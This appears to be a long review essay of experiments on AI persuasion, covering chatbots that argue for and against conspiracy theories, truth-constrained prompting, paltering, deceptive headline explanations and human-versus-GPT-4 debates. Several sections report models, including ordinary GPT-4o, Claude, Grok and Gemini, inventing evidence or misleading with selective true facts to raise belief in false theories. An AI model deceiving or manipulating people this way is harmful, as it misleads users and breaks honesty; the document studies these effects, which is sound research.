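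Replications are a better reason to believe the result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced it in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a similar effect, though their team includes all three of the original researchers.

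### The ingredient that mattered

Besides facts, a conversation of this kind involves patience, a confident tone, and a partner that people may consider neutral. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment that changed these features one at a time in conversations between GPT-4 and 1,290 conspiracy believers.

| Change to the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
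|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| Instruction to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Framing as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warning that the AI would try to change the participant's mind | 9.1 |
| Instruction to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The 2025 preprint of *Just the facts* described the remaining effect as null, while the 2026 version reports a small fall in ratings that is distinguishable from zero. That fall may overstate the effect, since people in the second experiment who chatted about something unrelated also lowered their ratings, by 1.4 points.

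Each comparison in the other rows could reliably detect only a difference of at least six or seven points, which is more than half of the full effect. The comparisons show that a large effect doesn't depend on any of those features, but several features could still contribute a little.

In one of the rows, halving the length of the replies cut the number of factual claims by about a third, from 26 to 18 per conversation, with no detectable loss of persuasion. If the number of claims were what persuaded people, some loss would be expected, although a small one could have gone undetected. Participants had already told the model why they believed the theory, so perhaps the few facts that answered those reasons were enough.

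The second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 believers, compared the conversation with a single message that answered the participant's stated reasons. The message had about 79 percent of the conversation's effect (range 58 to 101 percent). Given that uncertainty, the result is consistent with the British finding that conversation does better than a static message. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect persists when people think they are talking to a person, so it does not depend on deference to a machine.

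Language models may reduce belief in conspiracy theories less when there is less evidence to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) concerns the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, when some Democrats thought the attempt was fake and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. In the study's earlier preprint, the effect was 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in the two 2024 experiments. We would expect this if evidence matters, but the participants and the theories also differed.

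*Just the Facts* can't separate the effect of facts from that of reasoning, because the instruction that made the model less persuasive barred both, and the model used stories and appeals to empathy instead. The experiment also can't show that the facts had to be true, since people who can't check a fact might respond the same way to an invented one.

### The same model on the other side

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility by having models argue both against conspiracy theories ("debunking") and for them ("bunking"). Their four studies had 3,996 American participants.

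People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and took part only if they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. Using undecided people makes the comparison fair, because committed believers' ratings have little room to rise, sceptics' have little room to fall, and the two groups differ in many other ways. However, the results may not apply to either group. A computer then randomly assigned each participant to bunking or debunking.

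In the first study, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to stop refusing requests. It was instructed to argue like a confident expert and allowed to invent evidence, whichever side it took. The typical conversation lasted about five minutes.

Average belief in the conspiracy theories started at 55. Arguing for them (bunking) raised it by 13.6 points, and arguing against them (debunking) lowered it by 12.1. The difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance, and its 95 percent interval runs from 4.0 points in favour of bunking to 1.0 in favour of debunking. Any truth advantage, meaning extra persuasive effect from being right, was therefore probably no more than about a point. These figures compare belief before and after the conversation, without a control group, but belief in the control groups of earlier experiments had hardly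 changed.

The second study used the ordinary GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place, which made almost no difference. The model tried to persuade people of the theory in 97 percent of the bunking conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points, while debunking lowered it by 12.9. One participant was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, but their confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied several pieces of fabricated evidence.

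Participants also thought the bunking model argued better. In the first study, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model. They also said it gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and they considered the two about equally unbiased. Yet the bunking model's claims were less accurate, averaging 65 out of 100 on an automated fact-check compared with 77, and the conclusions it argued for were nearly always false. The researchers suggest that participants favored the bunking model because it agreed with them, since they had chosen theories they found partly plausible.

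In one result, which pools all four studies, the paper reports that participants rated the debunking model 0.23 standard deviations higher. This contradicts the first two studies and the paper's own discussion. For it to be right, participants in the other two studies would have had to prefer the debunking model by well over half a standard deviation. It seems more likely that someone reversed the direction of the comparison.

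Debunking produced very large changes in belief more often. In the first study, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues think this may show that truth has an advantage in producing the changes that matter most. But some of the difference could come from the scale. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, and the reverse is true for someone who starts at 35. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room for a very large fall than for a very large rise.

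### Forbidding the model to lie

The third study used the ordinary GPT-4o again, with 818 new participants. The researchers no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Bunking effect (points) | Debunking effect (points) | Accuracy of claims when bunking | Accuracy of claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 65.0 | 77.2 |
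| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o with truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 85.6 | 89.9 |

With the constraint, bunking lost more than half of its effect, but debunking lost little or nothing. The share of clearly false claims in the bunking conversations fell from 23 percent to 6 percent.

Some of the loss came from conversations in which the model didn't do as it was told. In 14.8 percent of the bunking conversations it failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85.2 percent the model did make the case, but it achieved only 64 percent of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had achieved, which works out at about 7.8 points. Together these give the overall result:

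0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

If the model had always argued for the theory, the effect would have been about 7.8 points. So of the seven-point drop from 11.9, about four points came from weaker arguments and a little over three from refusals and reversals. In their discussion, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the drop "largely" to the model not complying, but by their own figures weaker arguments account for at least half of it.

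This split is rough because the model may have refused mainly on the theories that were hardest to defend, so the researchers also compared bunking with debunking only in conversations where the model would have followed either instruction. Bunking was still 3.1 points weaker, but the interval (0.1 to 6.1) only just excludes zero.

The arguments most likely got weaker because the true facts that can be made to support a false theory are less striking than invented ones. The number of claims can't easily explain the change, since conversations contained 12.6 checkable claims without the constraint and 12.0 with it, averaged over both sides. The British political study found no benefit from a mild instruction to fabricate information, but a persuader on an ordinary policy question usually has plenty of true facts to use on either side.

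More accurate debunking doesn't seem to have been more persuasive. The debunking model's average accuracy rose from 77 to 87 to 90 across the three studies, but its effect stayed between 11 and 13 points. The truth constraint gave debunking an advantage because it took useful material away from the model arguing for the conspiracy theories.

Participants were not randomly assigned between the second and third studies. Those in the third were about eleven years younger on average, and the researchers hadn't registered a separate analysis plan for it. Differences between the samples are unlikely to explain the difference in the bunking effect, because the debunking effect stayed steady. But the studies compared forbidding lies with openly permitting them. Most instructions to a chatbot do neither, so the effect of bunking under ordinary instructions could lie anywhere between the two results.

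### Every claim true and the conclusion false

A model that has to be accurate can still mislead people by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose a Millbrook resident suspects that the council brought in the 30 km/h limit to make money from fines. A chatbot told to support this theory using only true claims might make the three below.

| What the chatbot says | What it leaves out |
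|---|---|
| Fines from speeding drivers rose from £40,000 to £90,000 in the year after the change | All of the money goes to the national government |
| The council's finance committee discussed the limit behind closed doors before the vote | The committee discusses every contract in private, and this one was for road signs |
| The company that supplies the speed cameras gave money to the mayor's campaign | It gave the same amount to her opponent |

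All three claims are true, but in this invented case the theory is false. A fact-checker who took the claims one at a time would find no errors. The argument still isn't cogent, because its premises, though reasonable to believe, don't give enough support to the conclusion. Anyone who knew the facts in the right-hand column would see that at once. The resident doesn't know them, so the three claims look like a pattern to her.

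An argument can therefore reach a true conclusion through false claims. In the first study, about 12 percent of the claims the debunking model made for its side were clearly false, even though the theories it argued against were nearly always false. Checking individual claims would have counted against that model and passed the Millbrook chatbot, whose conclusion was false.

The researchers think that the truth-constrained model was paltering, or misleading people with true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, bunking (arguing for a conspiracy theory) still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in their first two studies, close to the overall averages. But people weren't randomly assigned to those conversations, some of which may have been about theories with more truth in them. The researchers also don't report counting misleading omissions in the transcripts.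 Paltering may plausibly explain why the constrained model still persuaded people, but its remaining false claims and confident tone may also have helped.

The automated fact-check also mixes the two tests somewhat. It scored every checkable claim that supported the model's side, including claims that only stated the theory. A bunking model's statement that "the government is spraying chemicals on us" gets a low accuracy score because the theory itself is false. Some of the accuracy gap between bunking and debunking must come from statements like this, so the supporting evidence alone may have differed less in accuracy than the averages did.

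### Four models from different developers

In the fourth study, 1,272 people each talked with one of four models that were among the most capable at the time. All four models kept their standard safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Share of bunking conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were clearly false when bunking | Change in belief when bunking (points) |
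|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini raised belief in conspiracy theories by more than GPT-4o had. They were about as effective at debunking, lowering belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points respectively. Again, neither bunking nor debunking had a consistent advantage, since Claude did better at bunking and Gemini at debunking.

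Among the three models that usually complied, Claude told the fewest falsehoods but had the largest bunking effect. Three models are far too few to establish how lying relates to persuasion, especially as they differ in many other ways. But together with the third study, these results suggest that some freedom to invent evidence makes a false case more persuasive, while inventing evidence for nearly every claim may not help further.

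GPT-5.2 mostly wouldn't argue for the theories. It openly refused in 16 percent of the bunking conversations and argued against the theory in 62 percent, so people who were meant to hear the case for their theory ended up believing it less. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues take this as evidence that a developer can build a capable model that resists instructions to argue for such theories. They don't know how OpenAI achieved this, and the results for the other three models show that greater capability doesn't automatically bring this resistance.

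GPT-5.2's result shows what the model would say, though it is easy to mistake for evidence that true conclusions are more persuasive. If listeners heard only one side, they had no chance to prefer the true one.

### Corrections after the deception

It would have been unethical to leave participants with beliefs they had been tricked into, so after bunking they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o that had the whole transcript and was instructed to rebut each false claim.

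In the first study, belief fell 19.2 points from its level after the bunking and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second study, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant whose confidence in chemtrails had reached 99 finished at 10.

The correction more than undid the bunking, but these people still ended up believing the theory more than people who had heard only the case against it. Debunking alone had lowered belief by 12.1 points in the first study and 12.9 in the second, so people who first heard the theory defended finished roughly six to ten points higher. The comparison is rough because the two groups had different conversations, but it suggests that the original deception still had some influence.

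In the fourth study, people who had talked with the debunking model also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed down. Bunking had worked as well as debunking when people talked with only one model, but after another model checked the claims, only debunking still had an effect. This may be the closest the four studies come to showing that true arguments have an advantage in changing minds. The checker was GPT-4o, which would presumably have labeled the theories false anyway, so a less reliable checker might not have sorted the claims as well.

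Real corrections would also rarely happen under such favourable conditions. The ones in these studies came within minutes, directly answered what the person had just heard, and followed an admission that the AI might have lied. Because everyone received a correction, we can't tell from these studies how long an uncorrected bunking effect would last. The two-month durability found in the 2024 experiments applies only to debunking.

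### What people would post

The fourth study also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it, though nobody published the posts. The researchers counted only posts that participants said they were more than 50 percent likely to share, and used five language models to classify which side each post took.

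After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Bunking did much less. The share who would post in support rose by about nine points with Claude and with Grok, though either increase could be due to chance, and did not reliably change with Gemini. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted what people would post about three times as much as bunking did. The paper also gives a ratio of 28 to 1 for the full sample, but it is that high mostly because GPT-5.2 argued against the theories it was supposed to support.

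Debunking and bunking had moved private belief by similar amounts, so belief change can't explain the difference. The difference also appeared among people whose beliefs hadn't moved in the direction the model argued for. The researchers suggest that people worry about their reputation and are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. Someone might come to think a theory is 70 percent likely to be true but not want her friends to see her say so.

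### Being right or arguing against

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also ran each participant's theory through their fact-checking system, which classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true. A model arguing against a theory was therefore almost always arguing for the truth, so the studies can't separate the two.

People had picked theories they half believed, and it may be easier to persuade someone by agreeing with their suspicion than by contradicting it. That would have helped the bunking model, and in the main finding it could have cancelled out a real truth advantage of similar size for the debunking model. The sharing results have the same weakness, since people might hesitate to post about any secret plot, whether or not it happened.

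To tell whether a conclusion's truth affects persuasion apart from the side argued, researchers would need a model to argue both for and against conspiracies that really took place, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. (Quiz questions with known answers allow a similar comparison.) In the 2024 experiments, 1.2 percent of participants named a conspiracy that was unambiguously true. The model didn't significantly reduce their belief, and its effect on them differed clearly from its effect on the other participants. This result is encouraging, but the estimate for this small group was a rise of 6.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 39 to a rise of 52. The model may also have avoided denying something that happened.

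The truth constraint could provide a sharper test. If it weakened bunking because few true facts support false theories, the pattern should reverse for MK Ultra, which was real. A model limited to accurate claims should have more trouble arguing that the programme never existed than arguing that it did.

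## Invented evidence and faulty reasoning in written arguments

An argument for a false conclusion usually contains false claims or relies on facts that don't support the conclusion. The Millbrook argument has both faults, since it gets a poll wrong and relies on a single town. A reader can in principle find faulty reasoning by thinking about the text, because the reasons and the conclusion are both on the page, but she has to check other sources to find an invented fact.

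If readers judge an argument by what they can see, invented evidence should reduce its persuasiveness less than bad reasoning does. Conversations are a poor test of this because a chatbot can drop a weak argument as soon as someone objects. A written message stays the same for every reader, and researchers can decide which faults it contains.

### Permission to make things up

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* in April 2024. Five of Anthropic's models wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on issues that few people have firm views about, such as the regulation of AI companions. Each model worked from four prompts.

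| Prompt | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Compelling case | An argument to win over someone undecided, sceptical or opposed |
| Expert rhetoric | The work of an expert persuader, mixing appeals to emotion, logic and credibility |
| Logical reasoning | Convincing logical reasons for the claim |
| Deceptive | A compelling argument, with freedom to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources |

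A participant rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. The argument's score was the second rating minus the first, averaged over three readers. Most people's ratings changed by one point or not at all.

The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall. Logical reasoning and evidence, accurate or not, persuaded people more than rhetorical and emotional language. Anthropic suggested that people may accept the information in an argument without checking it.

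That may well be right, but the experiment is weak support for it. The write-up reports tests of the differences between models, but not of the difference between the deceptive prompt and the logical one. It also doesn't say how often the models invented evidence when they were allowed to. And the prompts differed in more than honesty. The logical prompt asked for reasoning, while the deceptive prompt encouraged facts and figures, and no prompt asked for real ones. The deceptive arguments may have won because they contained more evidence, in which case true evidence might have done just as well.

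Three readers per argument is also very few. A later reanalysis of the published ratings compared 795 pairs of readers who had read the same argument and started from the same rating. The two readers moved by the same amount in only 52 percent of pairs, and one reader's change explained about 4 percent of the variation in the other's. With agreement that low, the average of three readers would correlate at only about 0.44 with the average of another three. Anthropic had reported that its models were bad at predicting which arguments people would find persuasive, but one reader's response is also a poor predictor of another's.

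The noise has less effect on the comparison of prompts, because each prompt's average draws on roughly 840 ratings, but it is a serious problem for anyone using the data to learn what a persuasive argument looks like.

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested invented statistics more directly, in short written debates between a person and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One prompt told the model to change the person's mind. Another told it to use realistic statistics and to invent them if no real ones existed. The two prompts moved people by 0.78 and 0.82 points, respectively, on a seven-point scale. But there were only 33 participants, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.45 points, so the study could have missed a large difference. A third version moved people by 1.15 points, but it combined invented statistics with personal information and a team of three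 model instances that planned each reply, so the result doesn't show which part helped, if any did.

One of their transcripts is more informative than the averages. Arguing against a participant who wanted companies to disclose their effect on the climate, the model invented statistics about how much disclosure would cost the companies, which were beside the point.

### Explanations for a wrong answer

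*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that compared honest and deceptive explanations of the same headlines. In it, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system told them whether the headline was true or false, and they could revise their rating. About half of the system's answers were deliberately wrong.

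People were randomly assigned to see either the AI's answer alone or the answer with a short explanation. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the explanations by completing the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...". It produced one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines.

| What people saw | Belief in false headlines (points) | Belief in true headlines (points) |
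|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when the wrong answer came with an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Wrong answers swayed people even without an explanation. Adding GPT-3's justification for the wrong answer increased the effect by a little under half, so readers were responding to the reasons as well as deferring to the AI's verdict.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or more emotional. The difference may instead come from the measure, which counts the size of a change in either direction. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't raise her rating much after an honest explanation, but she can lower it by most of the scale after a deceptive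 one. The comparison was also not in the researchers' preregistered analysis plan. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, the project's web page, lists another paper whose title describes deceptive explanations as "just as convincing as honest". It is safer to conclude that deceptive explanations were at least as persuasive as honest ones than that they were more persuasive.

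People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected. In the version with explanations, people who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false one.

### Explanations that don't support the answer

Some of the deceptive explanations were also badly reasoned, so this is one of the few experiments that can show whether bad reasoning reduces persuasion. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports the figures. The researchers split each explanation into premises and a conclusion. They called it logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's answer was right, and invalid if the answer could still be wrong even if the explanation were true. All four headlines below are false, and the AI called each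 one true.

| False headline | Explanation for calling it true | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Michelle Obama thinks she and her husband deserve Supreme Court appointments | She made "that exact prediction" at a fundraiser | Valid |
| Elon Musk offers to buy and then delete Facebook | Musk has offered to buy Facebook | Valid |
| Planned Parenthood announced "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2 | It announced a bus tour to publicise a different campaign | Invalid |
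| Michelle Obama files for divorce | A quotation says that electing Hillary Clinton would amount to a third Obama term | Invalid |

Invalid explanations were less persuasive. When the AI called a false headline true, an invalid explanation was associated with 0.35 points less belief on the five-point scale, a difference that chance would produce about 2 percent of the time. (One sentence in the preprint says that invalid explanations increased belief, but the coefficient, heading and conclusion all indicate the opposite.) The small Dutch experiment with planted flaws had found no such reduction in persuasiveness.

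This is evidence that bad reasoning can make a persuader less effective, but the reduction was modest. The AI's answer alone, without reasons, had raised belief in false headlines by twice that amount. The reduction also didn't appear elsewhere. For true headlines that the AI called false, the estimate was −0.31, which could be chance and is in the wrong direction, since readers who rejected a bad reason for doubting a true headline should have believed it more. In a parallel experiment with 610 people and trivia statements, invalid explanations made no significant difference.

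The main result also rests on few explanations. If about half of the 28 headlines were false, it compares roughly seven valid explanations with seven invalid ones. The analysis assumed that errors were independent across ratings, although hundreds of people rated the same few texts. One or two unusually silly explanations could account for much of the difference, and the quotation about Hillary Clinton is a good candidate.

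In the examples, the flaw readers caught in the invalid explanations was mostly irrelevance to the headline, which is about the easiest fault to spot. Readers who notice that a remark about an election doesn't show that anyone filed for divorce might still miss the closed high street in the Millbrook argument. The valid explanations aren't good arguments either. Several do little more than repeat all or part of the headline, and the one about Musk doesn't mention deleting Facebook.

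A valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion, so every valid explanation of why a false headline was true had to contain a false premise, while an invalid explanation could rely on true premises alone. The experiment therefore compared two ways of misleading people, and stating a falsehood that supported the conclusion worked better than reasoning invalidly.

A later analysis in the same paper suggests why. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 separately estimate how likely the public would be to think that each statement in a deceptive explanation was true and that it supported the AI's answer. Explanations that seemed to support the answer changed beliefs more, for both true and false headlines, but how true the statements seemed had no reliable effect. GPT-4 was guessing at readers' views, so its estimates are closer to perceived argument strength than to argument quality. Still,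 the results are consistent with readers considering whether a reason supports the conclusion without considering where the reason came from.

### Rewording a fallacy

Readers can only penalise bad reasoning that they notice, and the wording of an argument may affect whether they do. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models reword 200 short fallacious arguments from teaching materials, each in four emotional versions. One argument is that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people are keeping them, which is an appeal to popularity. A reworded version adds a description of ferrets darting playfully around the room.

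Three people read each of the 1,000 arguments. They chose which of five fallacies it contained, or "none", and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5.

They labelled about 91 percent of the original arguments fallacious and about 86 percent of the emotionally reworded ones, a relative fall of 5.5 percent. Their accuracy in naming the right fallacy fell further, by 14.5 percent on a standard score. But the emotional versions were only negligibly more convincing than the originals, by 0.04 standard deviations.

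Convincingness ratings differed most between arguments in which readers saw a fallacy and arguments in which they didn't. When readers chose "none", their ratings were 0.9 standard deviations above average. For every type of fallacy they reported, ratings were close to average or below it. Nearly all of the arguments were fallacious, so readers who chose "none" had usually missed the fallacy.

Emotional wording hid some flaws, and arguments whose flaws went unnoticed were rated much higher, yet ratings hardly rose overall. The small number of arguments affected explains most of this apparent conflict. The rewording let about five more arguments in every hundred pass as free of fallacies. If each of those gained about one standard deviation, the average would rise by about 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Chen and colleagues observed. Emotional wording may have worked by hiding flaws in a small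 share of arguments.

One result doesn't fit this account. When the models only swapped in loaded words, such as "heartbreakingly" and "tragically", readers became noticeably worse at naming the fallacy but found the arguments slightly less convincing than the originals. Some readers may have disliked the style enough to cancel any benefit to the argument.

Being convinced could also cause a reader to miss a fallacy. Someone who likes ferrets may find the conclusion obvious and so see nothing wrong with the argument. Each reader made both judgements at the same time, and nobody randomly assigned which readers would notice the flaw. The fallacies also varied slightly, since the models preserved the original reasoning in 89 percent of the cases sampled.

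The high detection rates are weak evidence that ordinary readers would notice fallacies. Five of the six possible answers were fallacies, so a reader who picked at random would have called 83 percent of the arguments fallacious. Readers had also just taken a quiz on fallacies and knew they were supposed to find them. Even the original arguments were mostly weak, and 59 percent of all ratings were the lowest possible. The study also didn't measure belief, so it doesn't show whether the arguments persuaded anyone.

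### The label on a comment

Whether readers mark down a fallacy also seems to depend on who they think wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logical accuracy of news comments, half of them fallacious, on a scale from 1 to 5. In one comment, the writer argued that fear of snakes has saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each participant rated 32 comments after a brief introduction to fallacies. The groups differed only in what the researchers told them about the author. In fact, people had written all the comments with some help from AI.

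| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments without fallacies averaged 3.84, and the label made little difference to their scores. A fallacy therefore lowered a comment's score by about 1.4 points when there was no label, but by only about half a point when readers believed that a human had written the same words.

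People in the two groups with human-led labels also finished about three minutes sooner, out of nearly half an hour. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that these participants relied more on shortcuts. Readers may also be generous to a person who expresses a point badly and assume there is a better argument behind it.

Both the size and the pattern of the effect are surprising. Most people would presumably guess that a human wrote an unlabelled comment on a news site, yet readers treated unlabelled fallacies much like those from an AI. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on a one-point difference. Like the study of emotional wording, the experiment measured how logical a comment seemed, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

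Three language models rated the same comments, and the labels made little difference to their judgements. But all three rated fallacious and sound comments closer together than people did when they saw no label.

If the result holds, readers would judge fallacies more harshly when they know a chatbot wrote them than when they see the same fallacies in an unsigned message and assume a person wrote it. Readers often make that assumption about AI-written messages. In one experiment in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), 94 percent of people who read such messages thought a human had probably written them.

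### Messages that seem more logical

Bai and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5 wrote short messages in favour of policies such as a public smoking ban, an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. Support for the policies rose by 3.6, 1.8 and 3.2 points out of 100 in the three experiments among people who read the messages, compared with a control group that read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing.

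In the first two experiments, other participants read messages written by ordinary people. These messages raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points, and neither kind of author had a detectable advantage.

When readers rated each message's author, however, they scored the AI as better informed and more logical than the humans, by about 3.5 points each, and as less angry. They thought the humans told more stories and were more distinctive. The AI's messages were no more persuasive despite seeming more logical, perhaps because the difference was small or because the human messages made up for it in some other way. The AI's more persuasive messages were those that readers thought used facts, evidence and logic, while the more persuasive human messages were those that seemed original.

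These are associations between impressions, and a reader who has just been persuaded to support a policy may remember the message as more logical than it was. Nobody checked the messages' facts or scored their cogency. The study found that the AI's reasoning seemed better to readers, but it gives no reason to think that the reasoning was better, and the AI's messages were still no more persuasive than the human ones.

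### What readers can notice

The evidence suggests that readers penalise flaws they notice, but that invented evidence usually has no flaw they can see. Readers penalised invalid explanations of false headlines and gave low ratings to arguments in which they saw a fallacy. But readers who could not check deceptive explanations gave them at least as much weight as honest ones.

Readers can reject invented evidence when they already know the conclusion is false. As a control, Anthropic had Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and readers' ratings hardly changed. Any argument against that fact had to contain an error, however fluent it was, but readers didn't need to find the error to know the conclusion was wrong. Readers can't reject invented evidence this way on subjects they don't know well, which for most people include most policy questions.

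Readers can miss a flaw even when it is on the page. The Dutch students had everything they needed to object to the planted flaws, but hardly any of them did. The same fallacious comment lost 1.4 points or half a point depending on its label. A fault's effect depends on whether readers notice it, and the difference between facts and logic matters only because it affects how likely they are to notice. Paltering, for example, is a fault of reasoning, but a reader can't find it without knowing what the writer left out.

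Inventing evidence produced no clear gain in either the debates with invented statistics or the British study's test of fabrication, so the asymmetry also doesn't mean that fabrication helps. Outside subjects such as conspiracy theories, where true material is scarce, lying may neither help nor hurt a persuader.

None of these studies compared belief in two versions of a message, one with an invented fact and one with a fallacy, among readers who weren't looking for either. The explanations of false headlines come closest, with perhaps fourteen texts. The rest of the case depends on comparing experiments that used different readers and scales, two of which did not measure belief.

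If readers notice faulty reasoning more easily than false premises, improvements in a model's reasoning protect them less than they seem to. GPT-3 sometimes gave reasons that had nothing to do with the headline, and readers judged those explanations less favorably. A more capable model would rarely make that mistake. When it argues for something false, its conclusion will more often follow from its premises, so the error will be in the premises, where readers are least likely to notice it.

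## Winning a debate and arguing well

Debates might reward good arguments more reliably than written messages do, because an opponent has good reason to point out flaws that a reader would have to find alone. But the opponent may miss a flaw too, and when the opponent does point one out, listeners still have to decide which side to believe.

### GPT-4 against human opponents

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 short online debates involving 900 Americans. The debates took place between December 2023 and April 2024, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

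A computer randomly matched each participant with either GPT-4 or another participant. The participant rated their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, from 1 to 5 before learning which side they had been randomly assigned to argue. After four minutes of opening arguments, three of rebuttals and three of conclusions, the participant rated the proposition again. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to use these details to make its arguments more convincing.

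The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the opponent's side. The table compares three kinds of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95 percent interval | Share of comparisons won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
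| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |

The 64.4 percent is easy to misread. Nobody declared a winner in these debates, so it isn't the share that GPT-4 won, and it isn't the share of people who changed their minds. It comes from the odds in the first row, which were 1.812 times as high as for an ordinary human opponent:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

Take one participant who debated GPT-4 with personal data and another who debated a human without it, both starting from the same rating. Leave out the pairs who finish with the same rating, which will be common on a five-point scale. In roughly 64.4 percent of the remaining pairs, the participant who faced GPT-4 agrees more with the opponent's side. The interval around that figure runs from about 56 to 72 percent. (The paper gives only the first share in the table, and the same formula produces the other two.)

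Without personal data, GPT-4 had no detectable advantage over human opponents. The confidence interval includes both a moderate lead and a small deficit for GPT-4, so this doesn't show that they were equally persuasive. When GPT-4 with the data was compared directly with GPT-4 without it, the difference was barely significant (P = 0.04). By the same arithmetic, the version with the data would win about 60 percent of untied comparisons with the version without it.

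Participants also argued for a side themselves, and defending a position for ten minutes can make a person more attached to it. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants on average moved towards the side they had been told to defend. So some of GPT-4's lead over humans may come from provoking less resistance rather than giving better reasons. Human opponents who received personal data had to read it and write their arguments within the same few minutes, which may be why it didn't help them.

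GPT-4's advantage can't have come from writing more, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage and its human opponents wrote longer texts. Without personal data, it was about as persuasive as ordinary people. This resembles the later contests with champion debaters, in which a model lost its lead when it had to write briefly.

The topics also limited how much facts could matter. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that the study excluded propositions people couldn't debate without looking up evidence, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. It kept questions like whether the penny should stay in circulation.

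### Better reasons or a better fit

A tailored argument might persuade a listener because it raises something she cares about and hadn't considered, or because it sounds like what people like her say. Suppose a chatbot knows that a Millbrook voter is 74 and retired. It could argue that slower traffic gives people more time to cross the road. If she crosses a busy road every day and had never connected this with the speed limit, she now has a reason to support a lower one. The chatbot could instead tell her that people of her generation have always valued considerate driving. That flatters her and gives her no reason to support the lower limit, but her rating might rise by the same amount.

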